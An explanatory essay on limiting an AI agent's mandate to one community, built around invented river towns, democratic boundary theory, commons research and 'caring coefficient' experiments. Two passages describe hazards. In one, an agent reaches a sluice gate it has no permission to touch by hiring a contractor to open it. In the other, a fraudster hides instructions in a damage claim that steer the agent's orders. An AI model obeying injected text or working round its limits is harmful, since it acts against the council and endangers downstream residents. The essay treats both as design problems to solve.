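# Limiting an AI agent's mandate to one community, and checking the limits

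## What it means to bound an agent to one community

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as reading files, sending messages, running other software and spending money. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Like a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can mislead its user, but it can also cause physical damage, such as flooding a street if it has a login to a water company's control system. Most agents are general products, with the same model booking travel for one customer and repairing code for another. The limits on each copy come from the accounts and instructions the customer gives it.

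Some researchers would instead start with a place or a group of people and build an agent for them. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have developed one such proposal since 2025 in a project called Civic AI. Their *6-Pack of Care* proposes many small systems, each of which a community can "own, inspect, correct, and switch off", in place of one powerful system that governs everyone. The six "packs" are design principles: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. The first four follow care ethics, a school of moral philosophy that starts from relationships and needs rather than outcomes or universal rules. They form a cycle of noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it, and hearing from the person in need whether the help worked. Solidarity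 extends the cycle across organisations, and symbiosis keeps each system local and temporary.

Tang and Green call such a system a kami, after the Shinto spirits that belong to particular places, such as a river or a grove. (The project later made the word stand for "knowledge artefact management intelligence".) In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Tang called for a "hyper-local, parochial moral scope", in which the guardian of a river does not also try to manage the forest. Tang treats parochialism, normally a fault, as a design requirement. In *6-Pack of Care* (2025), an episode of the podcast Accelerating AI Ethics, Tang described a kami as a system that is tied to one place or community and attends only to the health of relations there. Tang added that people can switch it off without regret once the community has healed or moved on. *Kami of the Commons* (2026) takes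 up the idea and examines what would follow if every shared resource had its own AI steward.

The main worry behind the proposal is concentration of power. Civic AI argues in its answers to critics that a world that runs on one system has one set of objectives to subvert and one off switch to disable. An attacker who captures one town's agent, by contrast, controls only that agent. The argument holds only if the local systems are really separate. A thousand town agents that run on the same downloaded model share its faults, and an attack that works on one may work on them all. The project claims only partial protection against an unbounded system that somebody else builds.

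The other main reason to limit an agent to one community is accountability. An agent for one town has identifiable people to answer to, and Civic AI holds that they deserve a say because the agent's decisions affect their lives, whether or not their input improves the decisions. Tang adds that a solution meant for everywhere tends to make every place more like the one where its designers live. In a conversation on archive.tw (2026), Tang similarly complained that a single cloud model takes data out of communities and strips away its context.

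Tang and Green offer all this as a complement to other work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Tang separates "vertical" alignment, whether an AI loyally serves its principal (the person or body on whose behalf it acts), from "horizontal" alignment, whether many such systems help people cooperate. An AI that is perfectly loyal to one town can still cause a good deal of trouble for the next. Tang and Green also warn that local scope "is a design choice, not proof of community control". A river spirit stays with its river by nature, but the boundedness of software "must be engineered", in the words of Civic AI's *Pack 6*. *Pack 6* lists mostly contractual and institutional means of doing this: caps on resources, an end date, pacts against expansion, and a named authority with the power to shut the system down. Much of the technical work on limiting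 agents comes from computer security, where researchers ask what a program with real credentials should be able to do.

### Upford, Downford and the five parts of a mandate

Upford and Downford are invented towns on one river, with Upford upstream. After a flood, Upford's council sets up a relief agent for six weeks. The agent can operate the town's pumps, hire contractors and read residents' flood damage claims. Water that leaves Upford arrives in Downford, and some people live in one town and work in the other, so their populations overlap. The example borrows from a case that Civic AI sketched, in which a "River-Steward" had a licence for six weeks of post-flood relief and could keep personal data for only 90 days unless the person opted in to a transfer. When a housing problem crossed the boundary, the River-Steward passed it up to a regional steward and logged the reason.

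Before Upford's agent starts work, the council has to settle five things. Together they make up the agent's mandate.

| Part | What it settles | Upford's version | A failure of this part alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community | Which people, places or resources the agent serves | Residents of Upford | The council takes its list from the electoral roll, which omits the tenants of a flooded caravan park |
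| Concern | Whose interests count in the agent's choices, and with what weight | Upford's households, greatest need first | The agent ranks streets by the value of the damaged property, and the largest houses get the pumps |
| Authority | What the agent is entitled to bring about | Drained streets and emergency repairs | The agent hires a firm to resurface the council's car park |
| Data | What the agent may learn, keep and pass on | Damage claims, for assessing relief | The agent copies a claimant's medical details into a builder's work order |
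| Term | How long the mandate runs | Six weeks | The agent is still hiring in week seven |

In each row, one part fails and the other four hold. The agent that misses the caravan park still ranks need correctly among the people on its list, stays within its powers, protects its files and stops on time. Fixing one part doesn't fix the others, so an agent that never opens a file it shouldn't can still drain the wrong street.

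Published lists of limits tend to cover only some of this. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on agents with persistent drives, would limit an agent's authority by resource, kind of action, time, budget and risk, and would let people revoke it independently of the agent. All of that falls under authority and term. *Pack 6* calls for a purpose, resource caps and an end date, fixed in advance. A designer could satisfy both lists without deciding who counts as a resident of Upford.

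Tang's "parochial moral scope" is ambiguous in a different way. It could describe the agent's concern, so that the agent gives weight only to Upford, or its authority, so that the agent acts only in Upford. An agent that weighs Downford's interests equally with Upford's but can operate only Upford's pumps is parochial in the second sense, and Downford has fairly little to fear from it. An agent that gives weight only to Upford but can act freely along the whole river is parochial in the first sense, and it would be a menace to everyone downstream.

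Concern here means the weights an agent uses in making a choice, and doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. Tang speaks on the podcast of what a kami "cares" about, but *Pack 6* states that "the Kami does not care", any more than a hospital bed does. Both can still be part of a system in which people care for each other.

### Authority, permission and reach

"What the agent can do" has at least three meanings. Authority is what the agent is entitled to bring about under its mandate. A permission is a specific operation that the enforcing software lets the agent carry out. Reach is everything the agent can in fact bring about, directly or through other people, programs and agents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes authority from permission in nearly the same way. In the survey, authority covers resources and effects, while a permission is a unit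 of policy for one operation or one kind of access.

Suppose the council wants the cellars on Mill Street dry. The fastest way would be to open the sluice gate at the bottom of the town, but the gate also sets the water level in Downford, and the council has reserved it for a human engineer. The agent therefore has no authority to open the gate. It has no permission either, because its account on the control network can operate only the pumps. However, it can hire contractors. The ordering system checks that the firm is on a register and that the price is under a limit, and an order to walk down and wind the gate open by hand would pass both checks. The gate is therefore within the agent's reach through operations that the software permits.

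Authority and permission can also differ in other ways. If the agent's pump login expires overnight, it still has authority to drain Mill Street but no longer has permission. The ordering system would also accept an order for a new fence around the bowling green, so the agent has permission to place that order but no authority to do so. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that access to a document need not include authority to send it on. Reading a claim and forwarding it to a builder therefore require separate decisions.

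Some notation shows why these gaps are hard to close. Let *A* be the set of effects that the mandate authorises and *R* the set of effects within the agent's reach. The agent cannot exceed its authority if *R* ⊆ *A*, meaning that the mandate authorises every effect the agent can cause. Permissions form a third set, *P*, which contains operations such as "start pump" or "place order" rather than effects. The effects of an operation depend on the river, the contractor and whatever else has happened that day. *R* contains everything that some sequence of operations in *P* could cause, including through other people, along with anything the agent could do by getting round the software. Removing operations from *P* will usually shrink *R*, but nobody can work out *R* from *P* alone.

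*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a grant to an agent should describe effects under a task, whereas present systems describe permissions on an interface. That is the right target, but it shifts the difficulty to predicting effects. Someone or something must work out, before the order goes through, that it will open a gate.

Outsiders can also exploit the gap between permission and authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) discusses the "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its valid credentials. A fraudster who hides instructions in the text of a damage claim might get Upford's agent to order work that nobody on the council wanted, and the order would pass every check. People who use agents seem to sense this gap even without the terms for it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, participants cared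 not only whether the system allowed an action, but also whether it matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could later reconstruct what had happened.

### A narrow mandate for a capable agent

An agent with a narrow mandate can still run on a strong model. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's technical capability, the role its instructions give it, and its operational authority, and holds that neither capability nor role enlarges the authority. In one of its examples, a research agent can compose a valid request to a stockbroker but has no authority to place the order. Upford could run its agent on the strongest model it can buy, one able to simulate the whole river basin, and still confine it to one town's pumps, contractors and claims. Human experts often work under similar limits,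 as when a brilliant barrister acts for one client in one case.

Dedicate, a chatbot that Green's institute built for family carers in England, is a modest example of a bounded agent. Its builders confined it to caregiving, so when Tang asked it what equipment to bring to a podcast, it replied that it did not know, though a general-purpose language model could easily have answered.

Weakness is a poor bound. A crude script with administrator rights over a regional water network has enormous reach and can do damage through a typing error. But capability does affect how well a mandate holds, because a stronger model can do more with the same permissions. A weak model might never produce the order to open the sluice gate by hand, which takes some ingenuity. Permissions that contained last year's agent may therefore not contain its replacement, even if the mandate is unchanged.

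Tang's own kamis do tend to be small. In another conversation on archive.tw, Tang described one that runs on an ordinary laptop, stores its memory and record of sources locally, and uses language models that its owners can replace. Tang gave ownership and independence from suppliers as the reasons, and a small model is a means to both. *Pack 6* also lets a local agent call on a frontier model (one of the most capable available) for a specific task, with the reason and duration recorded, before it returns to running locally. This need not widen the agent's mandate, provided the request contains no data that the mandate requires to stay local.

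### Specifying, enforcing and verifying a bound

Specifying a bound means stating it precisely enough that people can tell a breach from an allowed act. Enforcing it means making attempted breaches fail. Verifying it means getting evidence that the bound holds from a source other than the agent's own account.

The council's resolution about the sluice gate is a clear specification, but pasting it into the agent's instructions would not enforce it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* accepts that such instructions may usefully steer an agent, but they do not by themselves create an enforceable boundary. Similarly, *Access Control for Agentic AI* holds that good values in the model are no substitute for authorization. A padlock on the gate, with the key in the engineer's pocket, would enforce the bound against both the agent and its contractors. A water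 gauge below the gate, which Downford can read for itself, would help verify that the bound is being kept.

Enforcement can also work perfectly when the specification is wrong. If the map in the control software puts the Mill Street pumping station on the wrong side of the town boundary, the software will block those pumps every time, and the cellars will stay flooded. Six weeks without a breach are weak evidence that the limits hold if nothing ever tested them. Civic AI's general guidance covers specification, enforcement and verification. Designers write the purpose, caps and end date into an "engagement contract" and use infrastructure to enforce them. Under the same guidance, outside systems should also check the caps in case an agent gathers too much power within its own scope, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own reports.

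Software can enforce some parts of a mandate much better than others. A timer can cut off the agent's accounts at the end of week six, and a file server can block access to a record. But the council, or perhaps a court, has to decide whether the tenants of the caravan park belong to Upford. Limits on concern are even harder to enforce, because the agent weighs different people's interests as part of making each choice, which leaves no separate operation for software to block. If the agent sends its last spare pump to one street rather than another, its permissions allow either command, and the log entry is the same whether its reason was good or bad.

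## Defining who belongs to the community

Upford's council must define who its residents are before it can tell its agent to serve them first or keep their files private. LaCroix (2026) argues more generally, in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, that a system can pursue a perfectly specified goal in full view of its overseers and still be misaligned because it serves one group at another's expense.

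A membership test is a rule that determines whether a person, firm or building belongs to the community on a given date. Software can apply the rule only if the rule relies on recorded facts.

### A register, a map and a river

The council could base its test on person, territory or resource. A test by person includes anyone listed on a register. A test by territory includes whoever or whatever lies inside a line on a map. A test by resource includes everyone who draws on a shared resource, in this case the river. The three tests give conflicting results in each of these cases.

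| Case | Register (the electoral roll) | Map (the town boundary) | Resource (users of the river) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A commuter who lives in Downford and works at Upford's bakery | Out | In at noon, out at midnight | In, since Downford's water comes from the same river |
| A nine-year-old on Mill Street | Out, being too young to vote | In | In if the council counts whole households, out if it counts account holders |
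| A woman who has fled to her sister's house in the next valley | In, until somebody updates the roll | Out by where she is, in by where her house is | Out while she drinks another river's water |
| A tenant of the caravan park who never registered | Out | In | In |
| A firm with a warehouse in Upford and its head office in the capital | Out, because firms don't vote | The warehouse is in, the head office out | In if the warehouse takes or discharges river water |

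Even with the map, which looks like the simplest test, the council has to decide whether a person must be present, live or own property inside the line, and at what time. Whoever compiled a register has already made the same choices. The nine-year-old is missing from the electoral roll because officials compile it to run elections. The river test follows the water most closely, but it limits the agent least because it includes all of Downford and every town from there to the sea. Tang's guardian of a river would have a community of that kind.

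Membership can carry some rights and not others. A chapter by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom in *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), sets out five rights that she and Edella Schlager had found in field studies: to enter a resource, to harvest from it, to manage it, to exclude others and to sell any of these rights. Someone with a day permit for a state forest has only the first right, and can sit at the picnic tables but not pick mushrooms. Many long-lived groups hold the first four rights but have never been able to sell them. Upford could divide membership similarly. The commuter might use the emergency shelter but have no claim on household repair money, and the firm might get its warehouse pumped out but receive no grant. The drawback is that each benefit would need a separate test, with its own mistakes.

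### Who votes on who votes

Somebody has to choose among these tests, and the obvious democratic course is to let the people of Upford vote. In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan explained why that cannot settle the matter. Theorists call the difficulty the boundary problem, and it takes four steps:

1. A binding decision about a community is legitimate only if its people made it by a democratic vote.
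2. Every vote needs a list of eligible voters before it starts.
3. Drawing up that list is itself a binding decision about the community.
4. The list therefore needs an earlier vote, which needs an earlier list, and so on without end.

Suppose the council holds a referendum on whether the caravan park's tenants belong to Upford, and the registered voters reject the proposal by 520 to 480. If ninety tenants had also voted, all in favour, it would have passed by 570 to 520. The result depends on whether the tenants can vote, which is more or less the question being voted on. A second referendum, on who may vote in the first, would raise the same question again, as Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) observe. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the real example of Northern Ireland, where a unionist and a nationalist could both be dedicated democrats and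 still disagree about whose referendum should count.

Whelan concluded that the problem was "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory". The economist Joseph Schumpeter had earlier accepted that every people could define itself however it chose. Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, replied that on this view nobody could call the American South undemocratic for denying Black citizens the vote. Upford's registered voters could likewise exclude the residents of the caravan park and still call the result democratic.

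Song (2012), in a paper also called *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, escapes the circle by arguing that democracy rests on values, above all political equality, as well as on procedure. People can judge a proposed boundary by those values without voting first. This rules out some lists for Upford but doesn't supply one. In practice, national electoral law determines who can vote for the council, which stops the regress by decree. The list set by that law is a reasonable place to start, provided someone can still object to it.

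### Everyone affected, or everyone coerced

Many theorists have looked for a principle that would identify the right voters without a prior vote. The best-known candidate, as Fung and Gray (2024) state it in *The All-Affected Principle*, is that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Arrhenius illustrates its appeal with an imaginary American referendum on where to hold a nuclear test. Fallout from one site would land on Nevada, and fallout from the other would land on Mexico. American voters choose the second site, and if territory determines who may vote, nothing about the result is undemocratic.

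Robert Goodin points out that whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Nobody can therefore draw up the list of voters by waiting to see whom the decision affects. Goodin's solution is to extend the principle to everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible question might affect. As Song notes, this means virtually everyone in the world.

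Upford's pumps illustrate both the circle and a partial way out of it. If the agent pumps into the river, the water rises in Downford. If it pumps into the meadow, a farmer loses the hay, and if it leaves the pumps off, Mill Street stays wet. All three groups need a say before anyone chooses. If *E*(*o*) is the set of people whom option *o* would affect, the electorate is the union of *E*(*o*) over every option on the agenda. A state's agenda is open, so the union grows until it covers everybody. The agent's agenda is much shorter, because it has a few pumps with a known maximum flow for six weeks, and a hydrologist could map the ground they might flood. A narrow mandate therefore makes the all-affected principle easier to apply to the agent than to a government. It doesn't make the principle easier to apply to the earlier decision to write the mandate, since the council could have included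 the sluice gate or anything else.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's expansive reading as the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. Song's objection applies to the narrower reading as well. If the electorate depends on who is affected by each decision, every decision requires a new electorate. People would spend their energy arguing over who may vote, and voters who will never meet again have little reason to compromise.

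Arrhenius replies that such complaints mistake an ideal for a procedure. The council can judge a workable procedure by how close it comes to the ideal, much as people can call someone tall without knowing their exact height. Arrhenius also denies that finding out who is affected requires a vote, since the answer depends on people's interests and the consequences of a policy. That seems right for Upford, where a flood model is better evidence than a vote, although the council would still have to decide whose flood model to believe.

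The other main answer includes everyone whom a decision subjects to coercion. In *The Democratic Legitimacy of Border Coercion*, Abizadeh argues that a state's border controls are legitimate only if both citizens and foreigners can take part in the politics that produce them. As Song sets it out, the reasoning begins with autonomy. Coercing people makes them instruments of someone else's will, so whoever does it owes them a justification. For Abizadeh, they must actually take part in the process, and a justification they could hypothetically accept is not enough. Border laws threaten both citizens and foreigners with force, so foreigners must have a part too.

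*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* replies that a state owes this only to people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely, which would exclude most foreigners. Arrhenius considers a closely related test, which counts only the people a law binds, and finds it too narrow for a different reason. Swedish law on nuclear plants doesn't bind the Danes, but they could reasonably want a say in the upkeep of a plant that stood just across the water from Copenhagen. Twenty years later, in *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstructed the most credible version of the subjection principle and still found serious difficulties. They suggest treating the principle as a subset of the all-affected principle.

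The coercion principle is a poor guide to who should have a say over a machine whose main effects are physical, such as the pumps. Starting a pump threatens nobody with punishment, so a pensioner in Downford with water in the kitchen has no claim to a say, while the bakery's commuter has one because the council fines people who park across a hose. If the coercion must also be involuntary and indefinite, the commuter probably has no claim either, being free to find a job elsewhere.

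Upford can listen to Downford without giving it a vote. *Who should decide* separates who makes a decision from what the decision-makers should consider. Song reports the philosopher David Miller's suggestion that a state could let foreigners it might coerce put their case to its legislature before it acts. Song doubts that this satisfies the coercion principle, but it is a sensible arrangement for a town with a few pumps. Upford could keep its own electorate and hear from Downford before the pumps exceed a set rate. How much weight the agent then gives to Downford's losses is a matter of the agent's concern.

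Song argues that territorial states should bound the electorate, with the other two principles used to adjust who is included at the margins. One of her reasons carries over well to an agent: a fixed electorate lets representatives know in advance to whom they answer, and an agent likewise needs a list of members before it acts. Her other reasons carry over less well because they depend on a state's power to secure rights and on the solidarity that develops around its institutions, and a town council has less of both.

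### Boundaries in lasting commons

None of these arguments shows whether a clear boundary works better in practice than a vague one. The best evidence comes from common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where one person's use leaves less for the rest. In 1990 Ostrom compared groups that had managed such resources for generations with groups that had failed. The successful groups shared no particular rules, but she found eight more general regularities among them. The first was a clear boundary around both the resource and the people entitled to use it. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong explains why this should help. People will limit their own catch, or help mend a canal, if they believe that others are doing the same, but if outsiders can take what they like, anyone who holds back loses out to them.

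Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the eight principles against 91 studies, from which they coded 77 cases. They split the boundary principle in two to separate who may use a resource from where the resource ends, such as who may fish and where the fishery ends. For each case they recorded whether the boundary was clear and whether the group had managed its resource successfully over the long term.

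| Clear boundary? | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users: yes | 39 | 31 | 79% |
| Users: no | 24 | 2 | 8% |
| Resource: yes | 31 | 22 | 71% |
| Resource: no | 11 | 4 | 36% |

Both associations are statistically significant, though the second only just (*p* = 0.049). The phi coefficient, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, is 0.69 for user boundaries and 0.31 for resource boundaries. Groups seem to cope better with unclear resource boundaries than with unclear membership. These figures don't prove that clear boundaries cause success, because they come from published case studies whose authors chose what to report, and because a group that is already doing well may find it easier to keep its boundaries clear.

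Critics in the same literature complain that the principle is too rigid. They cite herders in dry parts of Africa, who have priority in a home territory but can graze their animals on a neighbour's land in a bad season, under rules that both sides understand. Ostrom accepts these cases but rejects the complaint, because a boundary can move with the rains and still be clear to everyone who uses it. A boundary is less useful when it exists only on paper. Her chapter cites a survey in a farming community beside Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, where almost 80 percent of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries, even though many maps show its limits.

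Upford's relief fund is a common-pool resource in this sense because every payment leaves less for the next claimant, so the council has good reason to settle and publish its list of claimants before it pays out any money. The floodwater fits the description less well, since nobody wants a share of it. Cox and colleagues also propose that user boundaries should match resource boundaries, but Upford's don't match because the river continues into Downford. Ostrom's remedy for such a mismatch is to nest small institutions inside larger ones.

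### Jurisdiction is not a map

Writing "everyone within our jurisdiction" into the mandate may still leave the council with a boundary to draw, because the law often defines jurisdiction by something other than territory. Article 3 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, for example, contains several tests.

The first paragraph applies the law to an organisation's handling of personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the handling takes place. If Upford is in an EU country, the law covers its claims files even if they are stored on a server in Virginia. The second paragraph covers organisations with no establishment in the EU when they offer goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they charge, or when they monitor behaviour that takes place there. The third adds places outside the EU where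 a member state's law applies under international law, such as an embassy.

Nationality and permanent residence don't determine whether the law applies. Suppose a Canadian company with no European office sells flood alerts to people in Upford. The law protects a Brazilian tourist who signs up from a hotel on the high street, but not an Upford resident who buys something in the company's shop while on holiday in Toronto. The woman who fled to her sister's house keeps her rights against the council even if the sister lives in Brazil, because those rights depend on where the council is established. Under a single article, then, protection can depend on where an organisation is established, where a person is and what a company is trying to do. A mandate that refers to "jurisdiction" therefore has to specify which law it means, and for what purpose.

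### Attesting membership, and getting it wrong

Once the council has a test for membership, someone other than the agent should attest that each person meets it, because an agent that admits its own members can enlarge its own mandate. The electoral office knows who votes, and the water company knows who pays the bills. The owner of the caravan park knows the tenants but may not want to disclose how many there are. A school can vouch for a family that has no papers. Each of these sources has gaps, so the council should accept several. Every attestation should include the name of whoever made it, the date of the check and an expiry date, so that the software can reject old attestations and a person with a wrong entry knows whom to ask for a correction.

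Registers also go out of date. If Upford has 4,000 households and newcomers replace a tenth of them each year, a six-month-old list will wrongly include about 200 households that have left and wrongly exclude about 200 that have arrived. A flood makes this worse because it moves many people at once, and the errors then fall mostly on the evacuees and short-term tenants who most need help. For relief, the council might count everyone who lived in Upford on the night of the flood as a member, so that people who flee the town keep their claim.

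Wrongly including someone and wrongly excluding someone rarely do equal harm. Let *I* be the harm from the first error, *X* the harm from the second, and *p* the probability that an applicant belongs. Admitting the applicant has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*I*, and refusing has an expected harm of *pX*. The council should therefore admit anyone for whom *p* is greater than *I* / (*I* + *X*).

Wrongly lending someone a pump for a night wastes a few hours of pumping, but wrongly refusing may leave a family in a flooded caravan. If the council judges wrong refusal nine times as bad, it should admit anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of belonging. A rebuilding grant calls for a higher threshold because the money is hard to get back and a fortnight's checking does little harm. If wrongly giving a grant is three times as bad as wrongly refusing one, the threshold rises to 75 percent. The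 same unregistered tenant could reasonably get the pump tonight and wait for the grant. Access to other residents' files calls for a still higher threshold, because disclosing details such as an address can't be undone.

Wrong exclusion is also harder to notice. An auditor can find the record of a payment to an outsider, but there is no such record when the agent never contacts an eligible tenant, and its figures may still look excellent. The council can look for people the agent missed by comparing the flood map with the register and sending someone to every flooded address with no name listed.

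## Limiting whose welfare the agent pursues

Once the council has a list of members, it must decide how much a member's loss should count compared with an outsider's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, under which someone is impartial towards a group, in a given respect, if their actions in that respect don't depend on which members of the group gain or lose. A professor can treat all the candidates for a job impartially, and all five of her children impartially, while giving her children far more care than the candidates. Upford's agent could likewise be impartial among Upford's households while favoring them over Downford's.

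Suppose that on the second night of the flood the agent can run its pumps at two speeds. Compared with leaving them off, fast pumping saves Upford 1.0 million in damage and costs Downford 1.6 million. Slow pumping saves Upford 0.8 million and costs Downford 0.1 million. The agent can also see from a gauge in the hills that a natural surge will reach Downford by morning. Warning Downford would cost Upford 0.01 million, mostly to call out an engineer to check the gauge, and save Downford 0.5 million, because people could move their cars and carry stock upstairs.

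### Four ways to write concern

Let *U* be Upford's net gain in millions, *D* Downford's net gain (negative when Downford loses), *w* the weight on Downford, and *L* a limit on the harm the agent may do there.

| Form of concern | What the agent maximises | Pumps | Warns Downford? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members only | *U* | Fast | No |
| Members, plus a smaller weight on outsiders | *U* + *wD* | Fast if *w* is below about 0.13, otherwise slow | Yes, if *w* is above 0.02 |
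| Members only, subject to a limit on harm | *U*, among options that cost Downford no more than *L* | Off if *L* is 0.05, slow if *L* is 0.1 | No |
| Everyone equally, with local duties | *U* + *D*, in carrying out tasks for Upford | Slow | Yes |

The first form gives Downford's losses zero weight, so the 1.6 million has no bearing on the choice, and neither would 160 million. The agent would flood every house in Downford to save one Upford resident from minor water damage. Ignoring outsiders is neutral only when nothing the agent does can affect them. Still, a designer can easily adopt this form by accident. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists usually consider only the agent and whoever sets its objective, while the law of agency also covers third parties.

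In a discussion of *Plurality and 6pack.care*, Tang has described kamis as "bounded, non-maximizing agents", and an agent that stops at "enough" would do less damage. But if the council asked only for a saving of 0.8 million, slow and fast pumping would both meet that target, and an agent that gives Downford zero weight has no reason to prefer the slow speed.

Under the second form, fast pumping is worth 1.0 − 1.6*w* and slow pumping 0.8 − 0.1*w*, so the agent pumps fast when *w* is below about 0.13. The warning is worth 0.5*w* − 0.01, so the agent sends it when *w* is above 0.02. If *w* is between those thresholds, say 0.05, the agent warns Downford about the surge and then pumps at full speed into the same river. Downford should therefore not infer from the warning that its neighbour's agent gives it much weight.

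A harm limit of 0.05 forbids both speeds, so the pumps stay off and Upford gives up 0.8 million to spare Downford 0.1 million. A limit of 0.1 would allow slow pumping. The advantage of a limit is that Downford knows the most damage to expect, because no gain to Upford, however large, can justify exceeding it. Within the limit, though, the agent gives Downford's welfare zero weight and will do 0.1 million of damage to save the doormat. Combining a small weight with a limit would cover both cases. Penalties for side effects, bargaining between the towns and liability for damage could supplement either the weight or the limit.

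Equal concern gives the best total here, but it needs the "local duties" in its description. Without them, the agent would spend Upford's repair fund in Downford whenever the need there was greater. The duties keep its job to draining and repairing Upford, and it uses the equal weights to decide how to do that job. It would still refuse to save Upford 0.8 million if this cost Downford 0.81 million, and the people who paid for the pumps may not forgive that.

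### Caring coefficients

Researchers have built agents with explicit weights on others' welfare, though only in very small simulated worlds. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) trained a robot to survive in a room with a wandering cat, where a collision could harm either one. The robot estimated the cat's prospects by calculating what its own would be if the two swapped places. It gave its own prospects a weight of β, the "selfishness" parameter, and the cat's a weight of 1 − β. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer, since the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it.

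Swapping places works only if the same things are bad for both parties. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead gave the agent a set of value functions for the others. A value function *V* assigns to each state of the world the total reward that someone can expect from then on. The agent acts first, and the others act after it has finished. On every step but the last, it receives its ordinary reward *r*₁ multiplied by a coefficient α₁. On the last step, which leaves the world in state *s*′, it receives:

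α₁*r*₁ + γα₂ Σ P(*V*) · *V*(*s*′)

The sum runs over the possible value functions, P(*V*) is the probability that *V* is the right one, and γ discounts future rewards. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". When α₁ = 1, α₂ corresponds to *w* above, and when α₂ = 0, the agent ignores everyone else.

To count harm but not benefit, they replace *V*(*s*′) with the smaller of *V*(*s*′) and *V*(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the state at the start. If the agent leaves someone worse off than before, the loss counts in full, but if it leaves them better off, the formula treats them as unchanged. Another version gives each person or group *i* its own coefficient, so that the last term becomes:

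γ Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(*V*ᵢⱼ) · *V*ᵢⱼ(*s*′)

Here *V*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th possible value function of person *i*. Upford could set αᵢ to 1 for each of its own households and to 0.2 for each of Downford's. Other versions consider only the least favourable value function, or only the person who would end up worst off.

The main experiments took place on a grid where two agents each had to make a box. Both needed wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory, and every step cost one point. With α₂ = 0, the first agent left with the key in its pocket, so to speak, and the second could not finish. With a small positive coefficient it put the key back on its way out. As the coefficient rose, the agent made larger sacrifices, eventually carrying extra wood to the factory at a cost of 12 points, although the second agent could have fetched the wood for the same cost or less. In a further experiment the two agents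 worked at the same time, with these results:

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds are calculated the same way as for the flood warning. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, and the second avoids losing 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent use the key first moves 8 points from the first agent to the second, so it is worthwhile only when the weight exceeds 1. A very small weight was therefore enough to produce almost all of the social gain.

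Giving a large weight to one outsider's welfare can hurt another outsider. In a different test, three agents wanted to reach an exit, and the shortest path crossed a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever anyone walked on it. The first agent gave its own welfare and the third agent's a weight of 1 each. When it gave the owner's welfare zero weight, it walked across the garden, and when it gave it a weight of 1, it went around. With a weight of 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which forced the third agent to take the long way too.

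The harm-only version has its own drawback. When the task was to leave a doll somewhere for the next players, the agent using the ordinary formula put it near most of them, while the agent using the harm-only formula left it where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one player. For the same reason, an agent following a harm-only rule would never send the flood warning because of its benefits, since the rule ignores the benefit to Downford but still counts the 0.01 million against sending it.

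The formula compares final states, however, so good and bad effects on the same person can cancel out. Alamdari and colleagues note that an agent might do harm and then just enough good to balance it. Something similar could happen in Upford if the effects of pumping and warning add up. Suppose the agent follows a harm-only rule with a weight of 0.15. If it judges each act separately, it pumps slowly and sends no warning, and Downford loses 0.1 million. If it judges the final state, its best plan is to pump fast and send the warning, which scores 0.825, compared with 0.79 for pumping slowly and sending the warning. The warning offsets only part of the damage, and Downford ends up 1.1 million worse off. A council that wants a harm-only rule should apply it to each act and impose a separate duty to warn.

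Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain where a realistic set of value functions would come from, or how to compare people whose rewards are measured on different scales. A million in damage may hurt Downford more than Upford if Downford is poorer, and a weight on money would not reflect that. An agent may also avoid finishing, since it is penalized for its effects on others only at the end. They prove that it will finish if every step carries a penalty, future rewards are not discounted and finishing is always possible. A fixed six-week term would be a simpler solution.

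Later work has extended the idea more than it has tested it. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the coefficients to subgroups. It suggests giving more weight to whoever is worse off or letting each subgroup vote on what it values. Its results are the grid experiments from the earlier work.

### Whether Upford may put its own people first

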